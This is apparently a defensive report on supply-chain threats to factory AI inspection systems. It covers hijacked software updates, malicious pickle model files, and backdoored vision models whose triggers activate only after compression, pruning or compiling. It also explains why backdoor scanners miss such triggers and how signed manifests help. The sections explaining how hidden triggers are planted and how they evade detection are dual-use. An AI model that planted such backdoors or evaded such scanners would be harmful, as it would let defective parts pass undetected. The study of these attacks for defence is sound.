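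*Jewelbug* describes a Chinese hacking group that got into the code repository and build systems of a Russian company and could have used that access to attack the company's customers in Russia. The group sent stolen data to Yandex Cloud, a service so common in Russia that the traffic was unlikely to look suspicious.

### A fake update for nearly 3,000 servers

cPGuard is a security program for Linux web servers, made by a company called OPSSHIELD. On 2 November 2026 an attacker uploaded eight fake versions, 5.88.12 to 5.88.19, to the storage from which customers' servers fetch their updates. Zorz (2026), in *Poisoned cPGuard update hits thousands of web hosting servers*, reports that about 2,950 servers installed one over the next 70 minutes or so and ran it as root, the Linux account with full control of the machine.

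The fake update was a short script that collected password hashes, login keys, database passwords and the administrator's command history, and installed a backdoor. According to OPSSHIELD's *cPGuard security advisory* (2026), it sent the data to OPSSHIELD's own licensing server, where the attacker retrieved it through a compromised account. A customer watching for connections to unfamiliar addresses would probably have missed the theft, because the data went to the maker of cPGuard.

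It is not clear whether the cPGuard program checked a signature before installing an update. Zorz reports that the attacker used a stolen key to the update storage. Such a key should only let its holder upload files, not sign them, so either the program did not check for a valid signature or the attacker could also sign files. A missing or ineffective check is more likely, because OPSSHIELD has reported only the stolen access.

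The attack took about ten hours from the first probe to the fake update. The day before, the attacker had registered as a customer under a false name and installed a free trial to study how the program communicated with the company. OPSSHIELD thinks the attack was so fast because attackers used AI tools to read unfamiliar code and write custom programs. This is plausible, but the timing alone can't prove it.

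OPSSHIELD released a version that removes the backdoor, but credentials copied by the script may still work after the update. The Hacker News' *cPGuard Update Channel Hijacked to Backdoor Linux Servers and Collect Password Hashes* (2026) gives an early count of 32 files that the attacker is known to have retrieved, each from a different customer server. A factory in this position would have to replace every password and key stored on the affected machines, including any that give access to the fleet manager or a PLC.

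### AOMEI's ten-minute windows

AOMEI Backupper is a Windows backup program from a company registered in Hong Kong. Between April and July 2026, attackers repeatedly changed files on AOMEI's update servers for five to ten minutes at a time, then restored the originals. Google's *Investigating Ephemeral Supply Chain Tampering* (2026) describes it as the first supply-chain attack its investigators had seen with such brief tampering.

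The program regularly checks AOMEI's servers for updates and promotional pop-ups. One settings file names a package to download and gives its checksum, a hash for checking that the package is intact. Another determines what the program displays and runs. Santharam, Praveen Kumar D and Somasundaram (2026) found in *AOMEI Backupper supply-chain compromise* that the program did not check a signature on either file, so the attackers could name their own package and supply the correct checksum for it. The program used an encrypted HTTPS connection, but HTTPS only protects files in transit, and these files had been changed on the server.

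Attackers briefly tampered with AOMEI Backupper's update servers, and machines that requested an update during those windows installed a backdoor that gave the attackers remote control. The Hacker News' *Attackers Tampered with AOMEI Backupper's Update Servers for Minutes* (2026) lists three confirmed windows: 10 minutes on 28 May, 6 minutes on 16 July and 5 minutes on 20 July. Google found affected organisations in 11 countries and thinks there were probably other windows that it did not see.

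How many devices a short window catches depends on how often they check. Suppose the 200 cameras each contact their supplier's server at a random time. For a window of 10 minutes, the expected number of infected cameras is:

- if each camera checks once an hour: 200 × 10/60 ≈ 33
- if each camera checks once a day: 200 × 10/1,440 ≈ 1.4

If a fleet manager makes one daily check for the whole plant, the average is still 1.4 cameras, but there is a 0.7% chance (10/1,440) that the manager downloads the malicious file, which it may then install on all 200. A 70-minute window, as in the cPGuard attack, would expose every camera that checks hourly. Waiting before installing an update gives other people time to discover the problem, but the delay helps only if the plant compares the file again before installing it.

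The short windows also made the attack hard to investigate. The researchers work for ManageEngine, which makes IT-management software. Its monitoring program recorded the attack on the computers of two unrelated customers on 28 May, but by the time one of them raised it with ManageEngine, the program that installed the backdoor had deleted itself. Martin and Greig (2026) report in *AOMEI yet to notify customers after hackers hijacked its software updates* that ManageEngine warned AOMEI in June and that, according to ManageEngine, AOMEI first blamed someone intercepting the update in transit. The attackers struck at least twice more. AOMEI found traces of them only after ManageEngine supplied the exact time of the tampering in July, and by 20 October it still had not identified or notified the affected customers.

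Some industrial equipment has the same weakness. Before version 2.31F01, the E3 Site Supervisor, a controller for refrigeration and building systems, used unsigned firmware packages, so someone with administrator access could install forged firmware (Armis, *Firmware upgrade packages are unsigned*, 2025).

A device can also check signatures incorrectly. Mender, which makes software for updating connected devices, disclosed a flaw that could let its client software accept a signed package after someone had tampered with it. An attacker would still have needed a way to deliver the package. Mender's server rejected such packages in testing, but a plant that delivered updates through its own system would not have had that check.

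### Nine flaws in Cognex cameras

An attacker inside the plant may not need to compromise the supplier. In September 2025 CISA published nine vulnerabilities in older Cognex In-Sight cameras and In-Sight Explorer, the Windows program engineers use to manage them. Nozomi Networks, an industrial-security company, found the vulnerabilities while testing an IS2000M-120 camera. Cognex confirmed that they affect the In-Sight 2000, 7000, 8000 and 9000 series with firmware up to version 6.5.1.

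The scores in the table measure, on a scale from 0 to 10, how easily an attacker could use a flaw and how much harm it could do.

| Class of flaw | Number | Score | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed encryption key in the software | 1 | 8.6 | Someone who intercepts an encrypted password can read it |
| Login that works again when repeated | 1 | 8.6 | Someone who records a login can reuse it without knowing the password |
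| Sensitive data sent without encryption | 2 | 8.6 | Someone on the same part of the network can read it |
| Access limits that the camera does not properly enforce | 1 | 8.6 | A restricted user can gain full control |
| Wrong permissions on important functions | 2 | 7.2 | A restricted user can change or disrupt the camera |
| Poor handling of repeated login attempts | 1 | 6.9 | Someone can disrupt access to the camera |
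| Weakly protected folder of camera backups | 1 | 6.9 | Someone can alter a backup that an administrator later restores |

The camera's protocol always encrypts passwords with the same key, which appears to be inside In-Sight Explorer, a program anyone can download for free. Anyone who extracts the key can decrypt passwords from any affected camera on a network they can monitor. Changing the password does not solve this, since In-Sight Explorer will encrypt the new one with the same key.

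The backup flaw would suit an attacker who wants the cameras to pass defective parts. Backups contain the cameras' inspection jobs, and every Windows user on the engineering computer has full access to the backup folder. An attacker could make a job less strict and wait until an administrator restored it, perhaps after replacing a broken camera. The administrator would have the authority to install the job, so the camera would run it without the attacker needing new firmware, a new model or a signature.

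Cognex does not plan to release patches. It considers these cameras legacy products and advises customers to move to newer series such as the In-Sight 2800, 3800 and 8900. Nozomi Networks noted that the camera it tested was still on sale.

SecurityWeek's *No Patches for Vulnerabilities Allowing Cognex Industrial Camera Hacking* points out that these cameras are normally on closed networks, so an attacker has to get into the plant's network first. It describes Nozomi's attack scenarios as theoretical. A plant that keeps the cameras can put them behind a firewall, away from the business network, and restrict who can log in to the engineering computers. Firewalls do not stop an authorised person from restoring an altered backup, so the plant would also need to compare the job with a trusted copy.

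### Flaws in Siemens Industrial Edge

Siemens Industrial Edge is a platform for running software, including AI models, on computers beside machines and managing those computers from a central server. In January 2026 Siemens disclosed an authorisation bypass in the devices, with the maximum severity score of 10.0. When deciding what the sender of a request was allowed to do, the software relied on a value that the sender could choose, so someone who had not logged in could act as a legitimate user over the network.

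The advisory lists no planned fix for most of the affected version lines, but device owners can move to a newer line, such as version 1.24.2 or 1.25.1. The advisory covers a kit that manufacturers use to build their own Industrial Edge devices, so a plant may have to wait for its device's maker to adopt the new version, test it and release an update. If the maker has stopped supporting the device, the plant may never get one.

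Siemens' *SSA-609469* (2026), published in April, describes an authentication bypass in the central server, Industrial Edge Management, with a severity of 7.1. If a device had remote access switched on, an outsider could impersonate a legitimate user and connect to it through the server. The flaw did not bypass logins for individual applications on the device, and Siemens released fixes for all the affected versions. By itself, the flaw let an attacker reach devices but not install software on them. However, a device that still had the January flaw would have been much less protected against an attacker who connected this way.

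In July 2021, a ransomware group exploited flaws in Kaseya VSA, a program that IT companies use to manage their clients' computers. The group took control of management servers and used them to install ransomware at up to 1,500 businesses. These servers already had permission to run software on the clients' machines, so the group did not need to compromise Kaseya's build system or update server.

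### How many of these attacks have reached factories

None of the Ultralytics, cPGuard and AOMEI cases is reported to have involved a factory inference device. The organisations Google identified in the AOMEI attack worked in IT services, telecommunications and higher education. The Cognex and Siemens flaws affect factory equipment and could be exploited, but neither case includes a known attack on a plant.

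In 2014 security researchers found malware called Havex in software on the websites of three industrial suppliers, one of which made high-precision industrial cameras. Havex collected information about the equipment on its victims' networks but was not reported to have damaged any. In 2017 Russian military hackers used the update server of M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian accounting program, to spread the destructive NotPetya malware. It disrupted production at the drug maker Merck and the food company Mondelez, although neither was the main target. A malicious update to an office program can therefore disrupt a factory even if nobody has tampered with its cameras.

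In all the hijacked updates, the attackers used a channel that customers had already allowed to install software. The cPGuard and AOMEI attackers needed access to a server at the supplier, but they did not have to exploit a flaw on the customers' machines. Those machines installed the malicious updates with whatever permissions were already in place.

Many factories rarely update their cameras and block them from the internet, so an attack lasting ten minutes would probably not reach them. But an attack that did reach a camera could be harder to detect. ManageEngine discovered the AOMEI attack through monitoring software on its customers' Windows computers, and a sealed smart camera usually cannot run such software. There might be no record of which file the camera had installed or what the file had done.

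The computers engineers use to build and train models are probably more exposed than the cameras. Mitchell (2026), in *Google warns of rise in open source supply chain attacks*, reports that the most far-reaching incidents Google and Mandiant tracked in 2025 and early 2026 mostly involved code repositories, software libraries and developer tools, and less often tampered updates. Training computers usually need internet access, and engineers download many libraries to them, as the Ultralytics users did. Even if a plant isolates its cameras perfectly, it will still install whatever model those computers produce.

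## Malicious models: files that run code and models that misjudge

A plant can receive a harmful model through a properly run update process, from a supplier that doesn't know anything is wrong. Opening the model file can run an attacker's program on the computer, much like opening an infected email attachment. Or the file can contain only numbers that make the camera pass parts it should reject. Antivirus software may detect the malicious program, but it can't detect the bad numbers because there is no program to find.

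### Model files that run code

Engineers train many image models in PyTorch, a Python library that traditionally saves them with Python's pickle module. A pickle file is a list of instructions that the loader carries out to rebuild the saved model. Some of these instructions call Python functions, so an attacker can add a call to the function that runs system commands, and the computer will execute it when the engineer loads the model.

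Security researchers have warned about this for years, but pickle remains popular. According to a count cited in *PickleFuzzer* (2026), downloads of pickle models from Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models, rose from 500 million a month to 2.1 billion in the two years to March 2025.

In February 2025 the security company ReversingLabs reported two models on Hugging Face that, when loaded, connected to a fixed internet address and gave whoever was at the other end control of the computer. PyTorch normally packs its files as ZIP, but these used 7z, which is probably why Hugging Face's scanner, Picklescan, did not flag them. Picklescan looks for functions on a list of dangerous ones, and researchers at another company, Checkmarx, found dangerous functions missing from the list. CyberScoop's *Hugging Face platform continues to be plagued by vulnerable pickles* reports that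 the analyst who found the two models thought they looked more like a test of a new method than an active attack. Rapid7's *From .pth to p0wned* describes other PyTorch files on Hugging Face that ran system commands to download malware.

Newer scanners work out what the instructions would do without executing them. One of these, *DITTO* (2026), missed no malicious files on its own benchmark and raised a false alarm on 0.7% of the harmless ones. That is good enough for a plant that downloads a dozen models a year, but on a public site where perhaps one file in 10,000 is malicious, it would raise about 70 false alarms for every malicious file it caught.

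A more reliable solution is a file format that cannot contain instructions. A safetensors file, for example, starts with a list of the name, shape and position of each block of weights, and the rest is numbers. PyTorch also has a weights-only mode for opening pickle files, which allows only a short list of harmless instructions. Some models need other instructions and will not load in this mode, which tempts engineers to switch it off.

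| Format | What the file contains | Can it run code by design? |
|---|---|---|
| Pickle (.pt, .pth, .pkl) | Instructions for rebuilding Python objects | Yes |
| Safetensors | Names, shapes and numbers | No |
| GGUF, mostly for language models | Numbers and settings | No |
| ONNX | Numbers and a diagram of standard operations | Not normally |
| TensorRT engine | Numbers and compiled GPU programs | Yes, so engineers should treat it as software |

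*PickleBall* (2025) notes that attackers could abuse ONNX in specific settings, but that nobody has observed a real attack.

Cameras rarely load pickle files. As in the Ultralytics case, the computer that trains the models is most at risk, because engineers often download a ready-made model to it and train that model further on pictures of the plant's own parts.

### Flaws in the program that loads the file

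A model file format that holds no executable code still needs a program to read it, and that program can have flaws. The file contains numbers that describe its layout, such as the length of each block, and an attacker can set them to values the programmer did not expect.

Suppose a program stores lengths in 8 bits, so the largest value is 255. A malicious file describes two blocks of 250 and 10 bytes. The total is 260, which does not fit, so the stored total wraps round to 4. The program reserves 4 bytes of memory and then copies 260 bytes into it. The other 256 bytes overwrite whatever was next to it, and a skilled attacker can choose those bytes so that the computer runs the attacker's code.

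A flaw of this type affected llama.cpp, a popular program for running language models on ordinary computers. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-27940* (2026), an entry in the Spanish national cybersecurity institute's flaw database, a malicious GGUF file could make the program write at least 528 bytes past the end of the reserved memory. The developers had fixed a similar bug in the same source file in 2025 but missed some places.

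ExecuTorch is closer to the factory floor because it runs PyTorch models on phones and embedded devices. Before a fix in 2025, loading a malicious model could overflow ExecuTorch's memory and potentially run code. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-54949* (2025) rates this flaw's severity at 9.8 out of 10. PyTorch's weights-only mode has also needed fixes. OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025) describes a way to run code even in this mode, and Ubuntu's *CVE-2026-24747* (2026) describes a memory flaw there that PyTorch fixed in version 2.10.0.

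The tools that convert models have similar problems. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, warned in 2026 about a flaw in Ollama, another program for running language models. Someone who uploaded a malicious file and had the server compress it could make the server copy parts of its memory into the new model. If a plant converts and signs models on one server, that memory might contain a password or a signing key. It is safer to open unfamiliar models on a separate computer that holds neither.

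### Models that misjudge

A model can also do harm without running unauthorised code. An attacker might cause general degradation, where the model misses more defects of every kind and catches, for example, 88% of them instead of 98%.

A targeted error affects one kind of ordinary input. A camera might find most cracks in iron castings but miss nearly all of those beside a bolt hole. The attacker doesn't have to alter the castings to cause the mistake.

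A backdoor makes the model behave normally until a trigger appears in the picture. Let f be the model and x a picture of an ordinary casting. A backdoored model meets two conditions:

- f(x) = the correct label
- f(x with trigger) = the attacker's label

In practice, the first condition means the model is about as accurate as a clean one, since no model is always correct. Suppose the trigger is a small dot of yellow paint and the attacker's label is "pass". The camera rejects a cracked casting without the dot but passes the same casting if it has the dot. A good casting passes with or without the dot, so workers could see yellow dots on good parts every day without suspecting anything.

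| Model | Cracked castings caught in a test of 1,000 without dots | What reveals the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 980 | – |
| General degradation | 880 | An ordinary test |
| Targeted error | 980, if the test has no cracks beside bolt holes | A test with enough cracks of that kind |
| Backdoor | 980 | A test with the right mark |

On the production line, an attacker who put dots on five cracked castings per camera per day would get about as many defective parts through as the 88% model misses by mistake, but the attacker would choose which ones.

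Someone who controls the training data can create a backdoor by adding pictures that contain a trigger, such as a yellow dot, and have the wrong label. The model learns to find cracks from the ordinary pictures, but the added ones teach it that a yellow dot means "pass". Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg demonstrated this in *BadNets* (2017) with a system that recognised American traffic signs. It misidentified more than 90% of stop signs with a sticker as speed-limit signs. It made the same mistake when the researchers put a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office.

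Attackers can also compromise a model through federated learning, in which several sites train one model by exchanging changes to its weights instead of their pictures. *Trustworthy Edge AI* (Sen and Dasgupta, 2026) explains that a malicious participant can send changes that reduce overall accuracy or plant a backdoor. The central server never sees the pictures, so it cannot easily distinguish malicious changes from legitimate ones sent by a plant with unusual products. The supplier can then sign and release the compromised model like any other.

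### Backdoors that appear after compression

A model can pass every test at full precision and then acquire a working backdoor when an engineer compresses it to 8-bit integers to run on a camera. Compression rounds each weight, and an attacker who knows the rounding method can choose weights whose rounding errors add up to create the backdoor.

Suppose the model gives each casting a crack score, rejects those above 0.5, and gives one cracked casting 0.80. A yellow dot changes the score through 100 pairs of weights, each with one weight of +0.0149 and one of −0.0151. Compression rounds each weight to the nearest 0.01.

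- Before compression, each pair adds 0.0149 − 0.0151 = −0.0002, or −0.02 for all 100. The score is 0.78, and the camera rejects the casting.
- After compression, each pair adds 0.01 − 0.02 = −0.01, or −1.00 for all 100. The score is −0.20, and the camera passes it.

Without the dot, these weights have nothing to act on, so ordinary castings get the same score before and after.

*Quantization as a Malicious Task* (Yang, Tsai and Yu, 2026) tested such attacks on ResNet-18, a common image model, using CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 tiny photographs in ten classes. After compression to 8 bits, one attacked model classified 90.2% of ordinary pictures correctly and put 98.2% of pictures with the trigger in the class the attacker had chosen. With a second attack method, the corresponding figures were 94.3% and 97.5%.

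The same researchers propose a repair that needs no retraining. An engineer compresses the model once, measures how far each weight moved, shifts the original weights slightly in the opposite direction, and compresses again. In the casting example, a shift of only 5% of the rounding error would move both weights of each pair across a rounding boundary, and the dot would no longer lower the score. On ResNet-18, the repair cut the first attack's success from 98.2% to 0.14%, while accuracy on ordinary pictures fell to 88.8%. On MobileNetV2, a smaller model designed for phones, attacks still succeeded 5.2% of the time.

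A plant would probably get worse results, because the published procedure chooses the size of the shift partly by measuring how often the attack still works, and a plant can't measure that without knowing the trigger. The repair also does nothing about ordinary backdoors that already work at full precision.

Pruning, which shrinks a model by setting its smallest weights to zero, can also activate a backdoor. *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (2026) reports an experiment with ResNet-18 on Tiny-ImageNet, a harder collection with 200 classes. The trigger worked on 0.7% of pictures before pruning and on 98.6% after pruning removed a tenth of the weights. Accuracy on ordinary pictures fell only from 57.5% to 56.9%. In MobileNetV2, the backdoor became reliable only after pruning removed half of the weights.

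In all of these attacks, the supplied model was malicious and the compression software had not been tampered with. In *Rounding-Guided Backdoor Injection in Deep Learning Model Quantization*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) instead started with clean models and altered the compression code that decides whether to round each weight up or down. Their code needed only 512 unlabelled pictures from CIFAR-10, and users normally supply such pictures anyway to help the software choose its settings.

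The results at 8 bits depended heavily on the model. A small vision transformer, a newer type of image model, kept 97.2% accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures, and the trigger worked 99.2% of the time. On ResNet-18, the trigger worked only 35.1% of the time, and accuracy fell from 92.1% to 88.9%, which a careful engineer might notice. At 4 bits, the larger rounding steps give an attacker more freedom, and the trigger's success rate on ResNet-18 rose to 87.8%. An attacker could distribute such code through a compromised software library, so a plant that trains its own models is still exposed if it downloads the conversion tools.

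### Backdoors that appear after compiling

Before a model runs on a particular chip, a compiler usually turns it into an efficient program for that chip, merging some operations and reordering others. Reordering additions can change the result because computers keep a limited number of digits. With three digits, adding 0.4 to 100 twice gives 100, because each sum rounds back to 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

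In real models, the differences are much smaller. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, measured them for three compilers and found none larger than about a millionth. For each model, all 100 pictures tested got the same label before and after compiling.

They then built models that exploit these tiny differences. When the trigger is in the picture, an early part of the model produces a slightly higher value after compiling than before. The researchers set a threshold between the two values, so that one artificial neuron switches on only in the compiled version. They trained the rest of the model to give the attacker's label whenever that neuron is on. The compiler was the official, unmodified version.

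The experiment covered six image models, three compilers, an Intel Xeon server processor and an NVIDIA RTX 6000 workstation GPU. The trigger did no better than chance before the models were compiled, but worked on 96.6% to 100% of pictures afterwards. On ordinary pictures, the compiled and uncompiled models agreed at least 99.9% of the time. The researchers also tested TensorRT, the tool that engineers typically use for Jetson modules, on a small CIFAR-10 model. Accuracy on ordinary pictures was 88.4% before and after compiling, while the trigger's success rate rose from 10.7% to 100%.

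An attacker can target one combination of compiler and chip. One model's backdoor worked 99.8% of the time with PyTorch's compiler on the GPU, but stayed at chance level in the other five combinations. A plant that tests models on an office computer could therefore miss a backdoor that works only on its cameras. The plant should test the final compiled file on the same type of camera, although this will reveal the backdoor only if the test pictures include the trigger.

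Chen, Peng and colleagues also examined 100 of the most popular models on Hugging Face. For 31 of them, they found pictures that the model labeled differently after it was compiled. They had searched for pictures on which the model's top two answers were almost tied, so the changed labels are not evidence that anyone had attacked those models.

### Flipping bits in memory

GPUHammer, the University of Toronto attack that Osborne cites, ruined a model's accuracy by flipping one bit. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar published it in 2025. It uses Rowhammer, a technique in which a program reads the same rows of memory so rapidly that electrical disturbance changes bits in neighbouring rows. The attacker's program doesn't need to write to the model's memory, but it must run on the same GPU.

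GPUHammer has not been shown to work on embedded modules. It flipped bits on an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation card with GDDR6 memory, but not on an RTX 3080 or an A100. The Jetson Orin NX uses LPDDR5 memory instead. Other researchers have used Rowhammer on phones with older LPDDR memory, so an attack on a Jetson is conceivable, but it would still have to be demonstrated.

GPUHammer also makes more sense against a shared server, where one customer can run programs beside another customer's model, than against an inspection camera. The camera normally runs only its owner's software, and an attacker who can already run programs on it may have easier ways to change the model. On a server or an industrial computer that several firms share, error-correcting memory can repair single flipped bits, though it reduces speed and capacity somewhat.

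### How much of this applies to castings

There are very few published experiments with backdoors in industrial defect detection. The image experiments on compression and compiling described here all used small photographs of everyday things such as animals and vehicles. Where the researchers named their hardware, they used server processors and large GPUs, not factory cameras.

A trigger is easier to recognise in a small picture. Chen, Zhang and colleagues used a 6-by-6-pixel square in 32-by-32-pixel pictures, which is 3.5% of the area. A paint dot 50 pixels wide in a 2,448-by-2,048-pixel picture would cover less than 0.05%, and it would shrink to about 13 pixels across if the camera reduced the picture to 640 pixels wide before running the model. The dot would also have to work on rough metal, under oil and at different angles, whereas the researchers added their triggers digitally and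 in the same place every time.

In a factory, though, the lighting, distance and background are nearly constant, and the castings arrive in almost the same position, so a physical trigger might work better there than on a street sign. This would need to be tested on real castings.

### How well scanners find backdoors

Neural Cleanse, one of the best-known backdoor scanners, searches for the trigger by finding, for each label, the smallest patch that makes the model assign that label to pictures of everything else. Changing a clean model's answers usually takes a large patch, so a label that needs a much smaller one than the others is suspicious. When Wang and colleagues introduced the method in 2019, it identified all six backdoored models they tested.

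Later tests have been less encouraging. *Quantization Blindspots* (Pandey and Ye, 2025) tested five defences on two backdoored models each. At full precision, the defences detected the backdoor in 2 of the 10 trials, and Neural Cleanse made both detections. After compression to 8 bits, the defences detected none, although the triggers still worked more than 99% of the time. Ten trials are too few to give a precise detection rate, but missing an obvious backdoor in eight of them at full precision is a poor result.

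Backdoors that become active only after compression or compiling are even harder to detect, because scanners work best on the full-precision model, where there is no active backdoor to find. Chen, Peng and colleagues ran four scanners, including Neural Cleanse, on their models before compiling, and the scores looked like those of clean models. The plant would have to scan the finished 8-bit or compiled version, but many scanners search by making small adjustments and tracking how the model's output changes. Rounding disrupts this search, and a compiled file may not allow it at all.

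Neural Cleanse's automatic test also cannot raise an alarm on a pass-or-fail camera, because the camera's model has only two labels. The test measures how far each label's patch size is from the median, divides that distance by 1.4826 times the median distance for all labels, and treats a result above 2 as suspicious. With only two labels, the median is halfway between their patch sizes, so both are the same distance from it. Both results are therefore always 1/1.4826, or about 0.67, however small one of the patches is. An engineer could still compare the patches by eye.

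### Backdoors that no efficient scanner can find

Better scanners will not catch every backdoored model. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir, 2022) proves that some backdoors cannot be found efficiently if certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe.

Their most general construction uses digital signatures. The attacker adds a check to the model for a valid signature hidden in the exact values of the input. If the model finds one, it outputs the label the attacker chose, and otherwise it behaves exactly like the original. The attacker keeps the private key and puts only the public key in the model, so anyone testing the model by feeding it pictures would have to forge a signature to activate the backdoor. The proof assumes that nobody can forge signatures efficiently, an assumption that signed updates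 also rely on. It covers any classifier, but only if the tester cannot look inside the model, where the signature check might be visible.

Another kind of backdoor stays hidden even from someone with the training data and every weight. Some training methods begin by choosing random numbers that stay fixed in the model. The attacker picks these numbers from a slightly different distribution that contains a secret pattern, and then trains the model honestly. Telling the two distributions apart would require solving continuous learning with errors, a problem that cryptographers have good reasons to think is hard. The proofs cover a method called random Fourier features and, under a different assumption, a simple type of neural network, but not the deep image models that inspection cameras normally use.

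The proof therefore rules out a scanner that can efficiently certify any model from any supplier as free of backdoors. A good scanner may still catch backdoors that use neither construction, such as those made by adding yellow dots to training pictures. The signature method would be awkward to use in a factory because two photographs of the same casting never have exactly the same pixel values. A code printed on the casting could carry a signature more reliably, but the model would need extra components to read and check it, which an engineer might notice.

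A plant can also protect itself without finding the backdoor. It can train its own model using tools and random numbers it trusts, so a model supplier has no chance to insert one. Goldwasser and colleagues also describe neutralising some backdoors while the model is running, by adding random noise to the input and combining the answers. This works when the trigger makes only a small change to the picture and the correct answers vary smoothly, so it would not reliably remove the effect of a visible paint dot.

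A second model, trained by different people on different data, can also check some of the same pictures. Suppose it checks 1% of the plant's 2 million parts a day, is as accurate as the first model and makes mistakes independently of it. If the attacker marks five cracked castings per camera per day, about 10 marked castings will be in the daily sample. The second model will reject about 52 parts that the cameras passed: 40 good ones, 2 ordinary misses and the 10 marked castings. A person who inspected all 52 would find 12 cracked castings, 10 of them with the same yellow dot.

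## What a signature on an update proves

A camera can check the signature on an update in milliseconds, without analysing what the update does. A valid signature therefore shows only that someone who could use the private key approved exactly these bytes. That person may have been the supplier's release engineer, an intruder on the signing server or a thief with a copy of the key, and the check gives the same result in each case.

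Suppose the plant's 200 cameras run version 12 of a scratch detector. Each of these updates could carry a valid signature:

- version 8 of the same model, which the supplier signed two years ago and which has a known flaw
- a model that finds cracks in iron castings, which the supplier signed for a different production line
- a version 13 that malware altered on the build server before the supplier signed it
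- a version 13 that the supplier built honestly from training pictures that an attacker had altered

Extra fields in the signed manifest can stop the outdated version and the castings model, but they cannot show that the supplier built version 13 honestly or that version 13 still finds scratches, because whoever controls the key also controls what goes in the fields.

### Signing a model that has several files

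The scratch detector might consist of a file of weights, a list of labels and a settings file with the score at which a scratch counts as a defect. If the supplier signed each file separately, an attacker could combine the current weights with a more lenient settings file from an older release, and every signature would still be valid.

OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), a format from the Open Source Security Foundation, prevents this by signing all the files together. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a process that works like this:

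1. The signing program hashes every file in the model, for example with SHA-256.
2. It lists the files and their hashes in a manifest.
3. It signs the manifest with the supplier's private key.
4. It saves the manifest and the signature in a separate file, called a detached signature, and leaves the model files as they were.

NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue this way since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. To check a model, a customer downloads it with its detached signature and NVIDIA's public certificate, then runs a program that hashes the files again and compares the results with the signed manifest. If anything differs, the program stops with an error.

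NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* tells customers to download the certificate from NVIDIA's own website. An attacker who controlled NVIDIA's download service could replace the model, the signature and the certificate together, and the check would still succeed. It is safer to download the certificate once, confirm its fingerprint with NVIDIA through a separate channel and keep that copy for later checks.

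OMS works with several kinds of key:

| Key option | How the plant knows whose key it is | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Bare key pair | Someone at the plant installed the public key | The key carries no name or expiry date |
| Self-signed certificate | Someone at the plant installed the certificate | Nobody else vouches for the name in it |
| Company certificate authority | A central company key signs each signer's certificate | Someone has to protect the central key for years |
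| "Keyless" signing through Sigstore | Sigstore, a free signing service, issues a certificate for a login identity | Signing needs a connection, and a thief with the login can sign |

"Keyless" signing uses a key only briefly. According to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the certificate lasts just long enough to sign one model. The service records the signature in a public log, so anyone can still check it after the certificate expires.

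A signature can only show whether a model has changed since it was signed. NVIDIA signs models just before publishing them, so a model altered during training or compression would still carry a valid signature. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) recommends signing during training and checking the signature every time someone uploads the model, deploys it or uses it to build another one.

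### Why the converted model needs its own signature

Converting the trained scratch detector invalidates its signature. Spoczynski and Melara (2025), in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, note that quantisation, pruning and further training each require a new hash and signature. They also point out that one signature cannot show what each of several companies contributed.

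The conversion server should therefore check the signature on the trained model before converting it. It should then write a second manifest with the hashes of the original and converted files, the version of the conversion tool and the settings. Someone signs this manifest, and the camera checks it. An investigator can later use the two manifests to trace the file on a camera back to the model that the data scientists trained.

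The trace is still reliable only if the conversion server has not been compromised. For ordinary software, a second team can sometimes repeat a build and compare the results byte for byte. This is harder with TensorRT, because it times several GPU programs for each operation and keeps the fastest, so two conversions can produce different files even without tampering. The second team would have to compare how the two files classify the same pictures, which is a weaker check.

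Computing time is not a good reason to skip the second signature. Spoczynski and Melara say that hashing a 100-gigabyte model on an ordinary processor can take several minutes. At that rate, hashing a 25-megabyte camera model would take about a tenth of a second.

### The fields that stop old and misdirected updates

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, has set out what an update manifest for small devices should contain. *A Manifest Information Model for Firmware Updates* (Moran, Tschofenig and Birkholz) describes the possible attacks and a remedy for each. It also warns that if attackers compromise the trusted supplier itself, "the possibilities for defense are limited".

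A version number that increases with each release lets a device block a rollback attack, in which someone installs an old, validly signed version that has a known flaw. For example, a camera running version 12 stores that number and refuses version 8, even if version 8 has a valid signature.

The drawback is that if version 13 turns out to be faulty, the cameras will refuse to go back to version 12. The supplier can sign the old files again as version 14, or each camera can keep version 12 in a second storage slot and return to it automatically if version 13 crashes. The second slot gets production running sooner, but it also lets an attacker who can crash the newest version bring back an old one. A thief with the signing key could also release a version with the highest number the cameras can store, making them refuse every genuine update afterwards.

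An expiry date protects devices that have missed updates. A spare camera that has been in a cupboard since version 5 would accept version 8 from an attacker because 8 is higher than 5. But if the manifest for version 8 contains an expiry date that has passed, a camera with a correct clock will refuse it. Moran and colleagues advise suppliers not to put an expiry date on the final version they release for a product.

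Vendor and class identifiers stop an attacker from getting a device to accept a valid update meant for another type of device. The class should reflect everything that affects compatibility, such as the hardware revision and the version of the start-up software. Suppose 120 of the plant's cameras inspect housings and 80 inspect castings, all on identical hardware. With only a hardware class, the housing cameras would accept the castings model. Each camera therefore needs one class for the firmware that all 200 share and another for the model it runs.

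Revoking a stolen key stops the thief from continuing to use it. Replacing the key built into a device is difficult and risky, so Moran and colleagues recommend using it only to approve other keys, which then sign the updates. After a theft, the supplier approves a new signing key and tells the devices to reject the old one. It must also re-sign any genuine update that customers still need, since the devices will now refuse the original signature.

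Requiring several signers means that one stolen key is not enough. Suppose a supplier has three keys, each with a 1% chance of theft in a given year, and devices require signatures from any two. If the thefts are independent, the chance that a thief gets at least two keys is:

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003, or 0.03%

That is about 33 times lower than with a single key, but only if the keys are separate. If all three are on one server, a single break-in exposes them all.

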